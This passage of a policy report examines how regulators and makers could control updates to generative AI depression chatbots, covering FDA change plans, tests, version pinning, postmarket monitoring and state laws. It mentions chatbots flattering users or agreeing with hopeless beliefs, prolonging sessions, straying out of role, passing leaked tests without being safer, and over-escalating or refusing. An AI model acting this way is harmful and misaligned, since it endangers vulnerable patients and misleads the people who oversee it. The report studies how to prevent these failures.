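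The plan would need at least two acceptance criteria. For instance, the new version might have to catch 95% of the conversations that clinicians have marked as needing urgent help, and wrongly escalate no more than 5% of the others. The 5% limit is probably too loose. If patients have 10,000 conversations a week and 200 of them involve suicidal intent, a chatbot that just met both criteria would correctly escalate 190 and wrongly escalate 490, so about 72% of the alerts would be false. A 1% limit would reduce the false alerts to 98, or about a third of the total.

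False alerts tire clinicians and may discourage patients from mentioning dark thoughts. Missed messages are harder to spot because a patient whose hint goes unnoticed is unlikely to complain. The maker would therefore need clinicians to read a sample of the conversations the chatbot did not escalate.

This change is a good candidate for a plan, provided the maker also checks that the retrained chatbot hasn't become worse at everything else.

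#### A warmer tone

"Make the chatbot warmer" is too vague for a plan. The maker could instead commit to retraining the model once, on a fixed number of replies that writers have made warmer and clinicians have checked. The new version would then pass only if patients rated it warmer than the old one without knowing which was which.

That test would show only that the change had worked as intended. The plan would also need to limit side effects, such as how much more often the new version may agree with a false or hopeless belief than the original did. The maker should check for these side effects with simulated patients who say they are sad, because warmth training raised error rates most when users expressed sadness in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

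A new persona would leave the chatbot's stated intended use unchanged. But if the original trial tested a brisk chatbot that set exercises, and the new one mostly sympathises, patients may no longer be getting the treatment that the trial tested. A plan could reasonably include a modest, one-off increase in warmth, but not general permission to keep adjusting the tone, because nobody could say in advance what the chatbot would eventually be like.

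#### A companion with long-term memory

In the third change, the maker gives the chatbot a name and a personality, lets it remember everything patients tell it, and has it greet them as a friend. This combines two changes that are easier to judge separately.

A change control plan could cover a narrow kind of memory. If the chatbot remembered only a patient's treatment goals and exercises, the maker could test whether it recalled them correctly, deleted them on request and kept them from other users.

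The companion persona is much harder to justify. The label could still name major depression while patients kept using the chatbot for company long after they had recovered. This looks like the shift in function that the committee wanted makers to avoid. A persona that acts as an always-available friend also conflicts with the committee's advice on screen time and reminders.

It is also unclear what the acceptance criteria would be. Dependence on a companion may take months to develop, so a test before release could easily miss it. Engagement, meaning how often and how long patients use the chatbot, would be an ambiguous criterion, because a patient who talks to it for three hours a day could be working hard at therapy or avoiding everyone else. The committee noted that the relationship between engagement, symptoms and outcomes may not be well understood.

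Going back to the old version would also be difficult, because withdrawing a companion could distress patients who had grown attached to it, as happened with Replika. The maker should apply for a new authorisation and run a trial that measures loneliness and contact with other people as well as depression.

#### A new foundation model

The company that supplies the foundation model may also replace it. The chatbot's maker can't describe this change in advance in the usual way, because the next model may not exist when the FDA authorises the plan. Digital Health Insights reports that the agency wants to hear what should happen if a maker can't fully specify future changes.

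The maker could define the change by its limits. For example, the plan might allow a newer model from the same supplier, with the same instructions, safety filters and written exercises. The new version would have to pass every test that the original passed, since a different model could change any part of the chatbot's behaviour. The maker would also need to test whether the chatbot stays within its role, because a more capable model might start suggesting diagnoses or commenting on drug doses.

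Even then, passing the tests wouldn't show that the new model treats depression as well as the old one. A plan for replacing the model is therefore most plausible when the chatbot delivers a fixed course of therapy and the model does little more than guide patients through it.

A more basic problem is that the supplier might switch the model without asking. A change control plan requires the maker to test a change before releasing it, but patients would already be using the new model before the maker had tested it. No wording in the plan could solve this, so the maker needs a way to delay the switch.

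### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA raised many of these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. The paper has 26 questions for the public, and the comment period closed on 19 October. It isn't draft guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA also left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) suggests that the ideas about testing before sale fit existing procedures, while some of the ideas about controlling devices after sale may need new powers.

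The law firm Covington says formal policy could take months or years. The FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. But the agency authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress passed a law on them. A chatbot maker could therefore propose a plan now and, if the FDA authorised it, set a precedent before any guidance appeared.

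#### The risk grid

The FDA is considering a grid that would place each function of a device according to what it does and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of activity:

1. giving information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for heart disease
2. giving information that does direct action, such as urging someone to go to hospital
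3. taking action under a clinician's supervision
4. taking action with full autonomy

The consequences range from limited to severe. Innolitics reports that the FDA's examples rate advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care as high risk. A directive answer would still be directive if it added "talk to your doctor". The agency may also rate functions for patients as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

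A depression chatbot would be hard to place on this grid because it might listen for twenty minutes and then tell the patient to leave a partner or call an ambulance. The FDA recognises that conversations can become more directive as they go on and is considering whether to judge them over realistic sequences of messages. That approach seems clearly right for therapy.

The grid works less well for changes of persona. A warmer tone wouldn't obviously move the chatbot on either scale, although it might make patients more likely to follow bad advice. A companion chatbot that never told anyone what to do could count as non-directive even if a patient organised every evening around it. The FDA could address this by including dependence among the possible consequences.

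Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

#### Testing a chatbot like a clinician

Medical boards examine a doctor's knowledge and skills rather than testing them on every patient they might meet, and the doctor then practises under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI, with standard tests first and then confirmation in more realistic settings. It would test the finished product rather than the foundation model alone.

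Innolitics describes ten areas that these tests could cover, and several are directly relevant to a change of persona:

- Emergencies: how long the chatbot takes to escalate as a situation gets worse, and whether it reassures people too readily.
- Staying in scope: whether long conversations, emotional manipulation or hostile prompts can push it out of its role. Refusing too much also counts as a failure.
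- Communication: whether it shows empathy, avoids coercive language and suits the patient's level of health literacy.
- Consistency: whether it gives reliable answers when a tester repeats or rewords a question, and in long conversations.

A maker could run the same tests after an update and compare the results with those from before authorisation. It could use another AI model as a grader, but the FDA suggests that graders should be independent of both the maker and the developer of the chatbot's underlying model. A company whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model would presumably need a grader from another developer.

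Lenz argues that the tests are essentially checks that device makers already carry out, under new names. More importantly, she points out that makers normally derive their acceptance criteria from design requirements, which describe what the device must do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write them for a device whose outputs vary. For the depression chatbot, somebody would have to decide what it should do when a patient is angry with it before anyone could test whether a new version does it.

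#### Questions 22 and 24

The FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative devices, from only requiring the maker to record a change in its quality system to requiring the agency's authorisation before the maker makes the change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes change control plans as one possible way to handle some anticipated changes.

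Question 22 concerns which changes a maker could handle within its own quality system. The answer should depend on how much a change affects patients, whatever technical method the maker uses. A single sentence in the system prompt telling the chatbot to "be a supportive friend" could change more conversations than weeks of retraining, but it would look trivial in a list of edits. The FDA recognises that devices can change through their prompts, safeguards and information sources as well as their models. A reasonable rule would let a maker simply record a prompt edit if the chatbot's behaviour stays within agreed limits on a standard set of conversations.

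In Question 24, the FDA asks how makers should detect changes that come from the supplier of a foundation model and judge whether they affect safety or effectiveness. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The maker remains responsible for evaluating the finished device, whatever the supplier does.

#### A confidential file on each model

To make that evaluation easier, the FDA has suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer of a foundation model would give the agency confidential information about it, and device makers could then cite the file in their applications if the developer allowed it. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its safeguards and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates.

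Of these, the commitments on updates would help most with behavioural drift. A depression chatbot's maker can run its own tests on a new model only if it knows there is one. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and makers would still have to show that their own devices were safe and effective.

The idea's weakness is that it's voluntary. In question 25, the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer attract healthcare customers. That may persuade a smaller developer, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has little reason to promise slower updates for the sake of a few device makers.

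### What businesses, doctors and patients want

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, as Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea of a risk grid but wants clearer criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, objects to testing for general "competency" and would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs more help. It also worries that sharp boundaries on the grid might lead companies to design products to stay just inside a lower category.

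Testing specific tasks would work well for the fix to how the chatbot answers suicidal messages, but less well for a new persona or model, which may cause damage in a task that nobody thought to test. A maker could reasonably test the task it meant to change in detail and everything else more broadly.

The Chamber also asks the FDA not to assume that a function is riskier just because patients use it. It argues that the FDA should consider whether there are adequate safeguards before an output affects a clinical decision. That standard fairly separates, for example, a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment from one that tells a patient to change a dose. But the depression chatbot would do badly by it, since the patient uses the chatbot alone and may act on its advice right away.

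Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers' groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight.

The providers have a strong case that developers should be responsible for updates, since a doctor who prescribed the chatbot in March can't be expected to discover that its model changed in May. But "developer" could mean the chatbot's maker or the supplier of its foundation model, and the maker may know little more about the new model than the doctor does. Holding the maker responsible would still be useful, because it would give the maker a reason to insist on advance notice in its contract with the supplier.

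When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the agency to keep to its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive.

### Technical ways to control updates

#### Version pinning

Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice to device makers, tells them to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers. Pinning would solve the most basic problem with supplier updates, since the maker could test a new model while patients kept using the old one.

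A maker can keep using the same model only for a while, because suppliers retire old models. Suppose a supplier gives three months' notice and the maker needs five months to test the replacement and get a new authorisation. Patients would lose their chatbot for two months, perhaps halfway through treatment. An authorised plan for replacing the model could shorten the process enough to avoid this gap. That is a good reason for the FDA to accept such plans if the tests are strong enough.

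Pinning a chatbot to one model version also preserves that version's faults. A company that had stayed with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have missed the safety improvements made that October. Chatbot makers therefore need a faster route for urgent safety fixes, in which they run a short list of essential tests before release and the rest soon afterwards.

The contract also has to specify what the supplier will keep fixed. A model name isn't enough, and the supplier might change the safety filters without changing the model. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a set of tests every night would be enough to detect unexpected changes to a cloud supplier's model. Nightly tests are cheap to run and would probably catch a large change within a day or so, but they could miss a small rise in rare failures.

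A maker could avoid depending on a supplier by running an open model on its own servers, as the researchers behind Therabot could have done with the open models they fine-tuned. Nobody else could then change or withdraw the model. But the maker would have to find and fix the model's faults without a large developer's help.

#### Regression gates

In software, a regression is something that used to work and stops working after an update. A regression gate is a set of tests that a new version has to pass before the maker can release it. For the depression chatbot, the tests might include conversations about suicide, psychosis, eating disorders and stopping medication, and every serious failure the maker has found.

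Gates make the acceptance criteria in a plan hard for a company to overlook under pressure. But they catch only the problems they test for, so a gate without a test for flattery wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

Adding more tests makes it more likely that a good update will fail by chance. Suppose an update must pass 20 independent tests before release, and random variation gives a good update a 5% chance of failing each one. The chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company that saw good updates fail most of the time would soon be tempted to rerun the tests until the updates passed. It would do better to use fewer, larger tests and decide in advance which failures must always block a release.

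The test conversations should also stay secret. If they are public, they may end up in a foundation model's training data, and a new model could do well on them without being any safer with patients. Innolitics says the FDA recognises this problem with public benchmarks.

#### Rules that clinicians write

A maker can control some behaviour from outside the model, as UpDoc does with insulin doses. For example, clinicians could write the message that patients see when they describe a suicide plan, and set rules for alerting a doctor. Other rules could end a session after an hour or stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. The message and rules would stay the same when the supplier replaced the model, so the maker could test them once and then check only that they still worked with the new one.

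The rules won't help if the model fails to detect when they apply, and they can also feel harsh. A patient who has just admitted something painful to a friendly chatbot might take a sudden block of standard text as a rejection, much as Replika's users did when their companions changed the subject. The maker should therefore test the switch from conversation to script, including what the chatbot says afterwards.

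Such rules can set limits on a persona, but they can't produce a good one.

#### Evidence of how the developer trained the model

A maker could also ask the supplier how it aligned the model, or trained it to behave as intended. Useful evidence would include the written principles behind the training, what the human raters rewarded and which behaviours the supplier tested. If the supplier had started to reward replies that users liked, for instance, the maker would know to test the new model carefully for flattery.

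This evidence is more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding whether a model is safe. Unwanted traits can spread through training data that looks harmless, so a regulator should still require tests on the finished chatbot, even when it has a good account of the training.

### Setting limits without agreeing on good manner

A serious objection to including any change of persona in a plan is that a plan needs acceptance criteria, and there is no agreed measure of a good therapeutic manner. A cognitive behavioural therapist may challenge a patient's gloomy conclusions, while a therapist from another tradition may mostly listen. Gentle teasing can help one patient and humiliate another. The committee said that trials of these chatbots need new measures alongside existing ones.

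The objection is right that a maker can't expect the FDA to authorise a promise to "improve the therapeutic manner", but a regulator can set limits on unsafe behaviour without defining ideal behaviour. Therapists who disagree about how much to challenge a patient would nearly all agree that a chatbot mustn't help users plan a suicide, tell them to stop taking lithium or discourage them from seeing their families.

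Floors work best when they describe something a grader can observe. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two graders largely agreed on whether a chatbot had suggested outside help but hardly at all on whether its advice was harmful. A criterion such as "suggests emergency help no later than the second reply after a patient describes a suicide plan" would therefore be better than "gives no harmful advice". Clinicians would still have to use judgement when writing the criteria, but they could argue about it before the test instead of after seeing the results.

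The maker can then test the floor directly. If a new version goes through 300 varied, independent conversations without breaking it, the maker can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This test is demanding, since a chatbot that failed only 0.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 conversations. The maker could reduce the risk of rejecting such a chatbot by running more conversations and allowing a small number of failures, set in advance.

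A chatbot that answered every sad message with a hotline number could meet every floor and still be useless. So the plan also needs limits on needless escalation and refusal, and some evidence that patients still benefit. For replies with no single right answer, the FDA has suggested comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. A maker could have experienced therapists compare the chatbot's replies with those of ordinary therapists, without knowing which were which. The experienced therapists might not agree on the best reply, but they could probably tell if a new version had become clearly worse than ordinary care.

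With these limits, a plan could cover a slightly warmer tone, and perhaps a new model in a chatbot that follows a fixed course of therapy. It would not cover the companion persona, because that persona could pass every test of a single conversation while a patient gradually stopped seeing friends.

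## Can monitoring after release catch harmful drift?

Some harms, such as growing dependence on a companion chatbot, would show up only after release. US device law already requires some monitoring, and in 2025 and 2026 the FDA asked whether AI devices need more.

### What device makers already have to do

A device maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The maker usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent a substantial risk to public health. Hospitals and nursing homes also have reporting duties, but doctors' offices don't, according to RAPS. A patient with a prescription chatbot would probably use it at home, so the FDA would depend mostly on the maker for reports.

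Legally, an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage. A suicide attempt could qualify if somebody connected it to the chatbot, but three months of slowly worsening depression probably wouldn't.

Makers must also keep a file of complaints, review each one and decide whether to investigate it and report it to the FDA. A complaint can be any message alleging that a device is unsafe or performs badly. If a patient types "you used to understand me" into a therapy chatbot, it is unclear whether the rules count that as a complaint, and the maker's employees might never see it.

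If a device turns out to be dangerous, the maker usually recalls it voluntarily. For software, a recall can mean fixing the problem or restoring the previous version. The FDA can order a recall if the maker refuses, as RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains.

The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some moderate- and high-risk devices, for example when a failure would probably have serious health consequences. This is the only one of these tools that could follow patients even if no one complained. But the maker has up to 15 months to start the study, and a chatbot that changed every month could go through 15 versions in that time.

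### What the reports have missed

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, and these devices may have had more users or more conscientious makers, so they weren't necessarily the most dangerous.

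The date of the event was also missing from 32% of the reports, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. Without a date, nobody can tell whether a chatbot failed before or after an update. Some manufacturers can also combine certain malfunctions into summary reports, which could make it even harder to link a failure to a particular version.

A low number of reports isn't reassuring either. Babic and colleagues describe a remote patient-monitoring system with only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A therapy chatbot that didn't alert a clinician to a suicide plan would fail in much the same way.

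The reporting system works worst for faults that show up only across many patients. If a program gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease and the person turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, since one in five such people should be healthy. But if it gives 100 people an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. Similarly, one clumsy reply to a grieving patient may be chance, but a rise in clumsy replies from 2% to 3% is drift, which no individual patient or doctor could see.

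Two studies compared the reports with recalls. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found reports for only 36 of 691 AI devices. Makers had recalled 40 of the devices, and 26 of those had no report in the database. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, many of them presumably the same. Of the 43 that makers had recalled, 29 had no report in MAUDE.

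Some of these recalls may be successes, because the maker found the fault before it hurt anyone. But they suggest that adverse event reports give poor early warning, and that the maker's own checks matter more.

Recall figures are also incomplete. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at whether devices without clinical validation had more recalls. The American Hospital Association points out in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the study left out software updates that makers hadn't labelled as recalls. If a chatbot's maker corrected a bad persona in a routine update, a study of recalls would miss the problem.

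Babic and colleagues propose that makers report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or changed how the device is used. Quarterly reports would be slow for a chatbot that changes monthly, but they would at least give researchers dates to compare with patients' complaints.

### The FDA asks how to monitor AI devices

In its September 2025 *Request For Public Comment*, the FDA asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use, including what data they collect, what prompts a closer look, and how they divide the work between experts and software. The FDA acknowledged that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic.

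The FDA's examples of drift, such as different patients or new clinical practices, again left out changes to the model itself. The agency was also most interested in methods already in wide clinical use, which hardly exist for therapy chatbots because it hasn't authorised any generative ones.

More than 100 replies had arrived by the December deadline, and MedTech Dive reports that they disagreed largely according to who would have to do the work. AdvaMed, a trade group for device companies, argued that existing quality rules were enough and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, might need no monitoring after release.

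That suggestion would be a mistake for chatbots. A developer can replace one locked model with another a day later, so patients could experience a large change even though neither model learns from them on its own.

Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association said that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff, and asked the FDA to add AI-specific risks to its adverse event reports. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors rather than clinicians to be responsible. This seems right for a chatbot that patients use at home, since only the maker has access to the conversations.

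Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that when an AI device goes wrong, patients experience extra appointments, confusion and distress, which the usual measures rarely record. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted companies to tell patients when they update a model. For chatbots, this would also improve monitoring, because patients who knew about an update could report whether things had got worse since.

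Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, has proposed a compromise that would require special monitoring only for AI devices that are unpredictable and pose a medium or high risk. Device companies could probably accept that for most of their products, but a generative therapy chatbot would be hard to exempt.

### Three ways to watch a chatbot

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI describes three kinds of monitoring, which Crowell & Moring summarises. Each would detect different problems in a therapy chatbot.

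In repeated benchmarking, the maker periodically reruns the tests the device passed before authorisation and checks the results against thresholds set in advance. This is well suited to detecting changes to the model, including ones the supplier didn't announce, and nobody has to read a patient's messages. But if teenagers start using a chatbot tested on adults, its scores could stay the same while its real conversations get worse.

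Independent clinicians could regularly read a sample of real conversations. They might notice problems that no test covers, such as a chatbot that keeps giving users reasons to prolong a session.

Drift detection software looks for changes in the people using the device, the data it receives or the components of its model. For a chatbot, it might track the length of conversations or the share that end with a referral to a crisis line. If referrals fell by half on the day of an update, the maker would know to investigate, but not whether the new version was missing crises or raising fewer false alarms.

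According to Innolitics, the FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency also asks how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee had already advised in November 2025 that monitoring should mirror the evidence collected before sale and follow trends over time, according to the agency's summary of the meeting. For example, if the original trial measured depression scores, the maker should keep measuring them, even though counting log-ins would be easier. The committee also suggested tracking how much patients use the device and whether they stick to the treatment. It wanted a plan for sharing usage information with the prescriber and a label that warns against overuse.

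Prescribers could be especially useful, because a doctor who sees that a patient's daily use has doubled since an update can ask why, which software can't do nearly as well.

### Why mental health is harder to monitor

The maker of an intensive care alarm can compare each alarm with what happened to the patient minutes later. But depression changes over weeks or months, so a patient might use three versions of a chatbot during one course of treatment, and no one could say which version helped. The worst outcomes are also rare, and the chatbot's maker may never learn of them. If a patient attempts suicide, the maker might see only that the patient has stopped using the chatbot, which also happens when patients recover.

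The committee also suggested collecting symptom scores, which would help to show whether heavy use is a sign of benefit or dependence. If use rises after an update and symptoms don't improve, the maker has a reason to look for dependence. Even if symptoms do improve, the maker can't rule out dependence, since a patient may feel better partly because the chatbot has replaced difficult relationships.

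A harmful update can seem to help patients if those it harms stop using the chatbot. Suppose 800 patients have a depression score of 10 and another 200 have a score of 20, so the average is 12. An update makes the chatbot colder, and the 200 most depressed patients stop using it. The average falls to 10 without anybody getting better. This two-point drop is about as large as Rejoyn's advantage over its sham app. To avoid this error, the maker would have to contact the people who left, or ask their doctors how they were.

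#### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 show that a company can monitor signs of crisis on a very large scale. The company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users, besides the 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning and a similar share with signs of heightened attachment. It wrote detailed guides describing such conversations and good replies to them, then used the guides to measure ChatGPT's traffic. It estimated that its latest update had cut replies that fell short of the guides by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject.

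This is close to the monitoring a regulator would want for drift, since it compares versions on real conversations. But OpenAI defined the categories, ran the measurements and chose what to publish. The figures cover people who showed signs of distress in their messages, so they leave out anyone who hid it and include some who were never in danger. The measurements also end with the chatbot's reply, so OpenAI doesn't know how many of these people were safe a week later.

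### Ten more people a week

A hypothetical chatbot has a million weekly users, 1,000 of whom are in crisis. An update raises the share of those 1,000 who get a poor reply from 2% to 3%, or from 20 people a week to 30. If one in ten of these cases leads to a report, the regulator sees three reports a week instead of two.

One extra report is almost impossible to notice. Even without the update, chance alone would produce three or more reports in about a third of weeks. If the regulator knows the old rate exactly, the number of weeks it needs for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, using the usual 5% test, is roughly:

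weeks = (1.96 × √2 + 0.84 × √3)² ÷ (3 − 2)² ≈ 18

If clinicians read the conversations of all 1,000 people in crisis each week, they see the poor replies directly, so the same formula applies with 20 and 30 in place of 2 and 3.

| | Waiting for reports | Reading crisis conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor replies seen per week, old version | 2 | 20 |
| Poor replies seen per week, new version | 3 | 30 |
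| Time needed to detect the change | about 18 weeks | just under 2 weeks |
| Extra people who get a poor reply by then | about 180 | about 18 |

Assuming one report for every ten poor replies is optimistic, because most poor replies wouldn't meet the legal definition of a reportable event and people in crisis are unlikely to write to the FDA. If only one in a hundred were reported, the regulator would need more than three years to detect the drift.

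The estimate for clinicians is also optimistic, because it assumes they always agree on what counts as a poor reply. Conversations with users in crisis are also hard to find. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about one person in crisis, so the maker needs software to pick out likely cases. The software will miss some people, perhaps the same ones whose hints the chatbot missed, so clinicians should also read some conversations it didn't flag.

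#### The cost in privacy

The software will also flag people who aren't in crisis, about 1,000 a week if it wrongly flags only 0.1% of them. To detect the change in just under two weeks, clinicians would read the private conversations of about 3,600 people, half of whom were never in crisis. But the maker could detect the problem 16 weeks sooner than it would from reports, and spare about 160 people a poor reply at a dangerous moment.

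For this one update, the review looks worth the effort. But the maker can't know beforehand which update will be harmful, so it would have to repeat the review for every update. With monthly updates, clinicians would read about 43,000 people's conversations a year.

Removing names from chats protects privacy only a little, since someone who describes a divorce, a job and a small town may be easy to identify. Asking patients for permission is fairer, but those who refuse may be the ones with the most to hide or fear. Some patients might stop mentioning suicide if they knew a stranger could read about it, which would make the chatbot less safe and the monitoring less reliable.

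An AI grader could read most of the conversations and pass only a few to clinicians. People would then read fewer private conversations, but a company would still be searching intimate messages for signs of illness. Clinicians would also have to check the grader after each update.

Some clinician review of conversations seems justified for a prescription chatbot. Patients in treatment already expect professionals to know what they say, and the company can explain the review before they start using the chatbot. Reviewers should see only as much of each conversation as they need, and the company shouldn't be able to use what they read for marketing.

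### Could more monitoring justify less certainty before sale?

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The agency's TEMPO pilot already lets some companies collect data before authorisation.

Innolitics, a consultancy that would gain work from such a policy, strongly supports it. It argues that a trial tests one version of a device months before launch, and that the maker has to pay for the trial before earning anything. Monitoring covers the versions people use and can catch failures nobody predicted. Its cost also comes later, when the company has revenue. This could have mattered to Woebot, which struggled with the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements.

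The argument is convincing for rare harms, which a trial as small as Therabot's can't rule out. A few months of well-run monitoring would reveal far more about them.

Monitoring is much worse at detecting benefits than harms. If the FDA had authorised Rejoyn's sham app and only monitored its users, their depression scores would have gone down and the app would have looked effective. Monitoring could show whether a product works only if the maker also had a comparison group. The maker could, for example, randomly choose which patients moved to a new version first and measure everyone's symptoms for several months, but that would amount to running the trial after the product was on sale.

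Patients would also bear more of the risk. People using a chatbot released after less thorough testing would be taking part in something like an experiment. They might not have staff watching over them, as Therabot's participants did, unless the FDA required it.

Evidence from existing AI devices offers limited support for caution. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Much of this gap may come from other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the researchers used a model to estimate the risk of recall within a year at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the plausible ranges for the two estimates overlapped heavily.

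Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the exchange. The agency's guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. Some of these controls may need new legal powers, and without those powers a maker might win early authorisation by promising to monitor its chatbot and then do it badly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

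If the FDA accepts the exchange, it should do so only for uncertainty about rare harms, and still ask for a controlled trial showing that the treatment works. It should also agree with the maker in advance on which results would require a return to the previous version. The maker has to keep that version available, and may need to arrange this with its model supplier.

Even then, a small product may not have enough users for monitoring to work quickly. Suppose a prescription chatbot has 10,000 weekly users and 2% of them are in crisis. Clinicians would have 200 crisis conversations to read each week and would need about nine weeks to detect the same rise in poor replies from 2% to 3%. If the maker released a new version every month, each version would be replaced before the clinicians had finished judging it. To catch changes this small, the maker would have to update less often or rely on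 tests with simulated patients.

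## What governs updates to assistants that are not medical devices?

Medical device makers must report serious harm and keep checking their products after release, but these duties don't cover ChatGPT, Replika or most wellness apps. Other laws do apply to these products, though most specify what a chatbot must do during conversations, such as referring a suicidal user to a crisis line. Very few cover what a company must do when it changes the chatbot.

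| Rules | Status | What they require for updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws on AI in mental health | In force since 2025 | Nothing specific, though Utah rewards regular testing |
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | Nothing specific |
| California companion law | In force since January 2026 | Nothing specific |
| California law on children's use of chatbots | Signed in September 2026 | A documented risk assessment, but perhaps not a new one for each update |
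| Colorado chatbot law | Rules due to take effect in January 2027 | Draft rules cover whether safeguards still work after an update |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In force since February 2025 | Nothing specific, but it applies to every version |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Continuing risk assessment for the most powerful models |

### State laws on AI therapy

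Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI and lets licensed therapists use it only for supporting tasks. Nevada bars makers from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also limits their makers' advertising and sale of users' data. Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont had passed similar laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

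Utah's law comes closest to covering updates. It gives companies a legal defence if they follow a written policy that includes testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. A company that tested every six months but retrained every month could still release five versions between tests.

These laws mostly apply to products that claim to provide mental health services, and *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) notes that they largely do not address the use of general-purpose tools for support. If retraining led an assistant to introduce itself as a therapist, its maker might still be liable under some of these laws for permitting the claim.

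### State laws on companions

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal messages and referring people to help. Most add protections for children.

Under California's law, a company that doesn't maintain such a protocol must not let a companion chatbot talk to users. An update that stopped the chatbot from referring people to a hotline could therefore put the company in breach, and anyone injured as a result could sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An update that made the chatbot colder or more flattering probably wouldn't break this rule.

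Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, is stricter about children. It forbids a company from offering children a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. The rule doesn't mention updates, but it would make a company responsible for foreseeable harm from each new version. Oregon's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to use clinical best practices to decide how a chatbot should respond to someone who is still suicidal after receiving crisis resources. This could push companies to test longer conversations.

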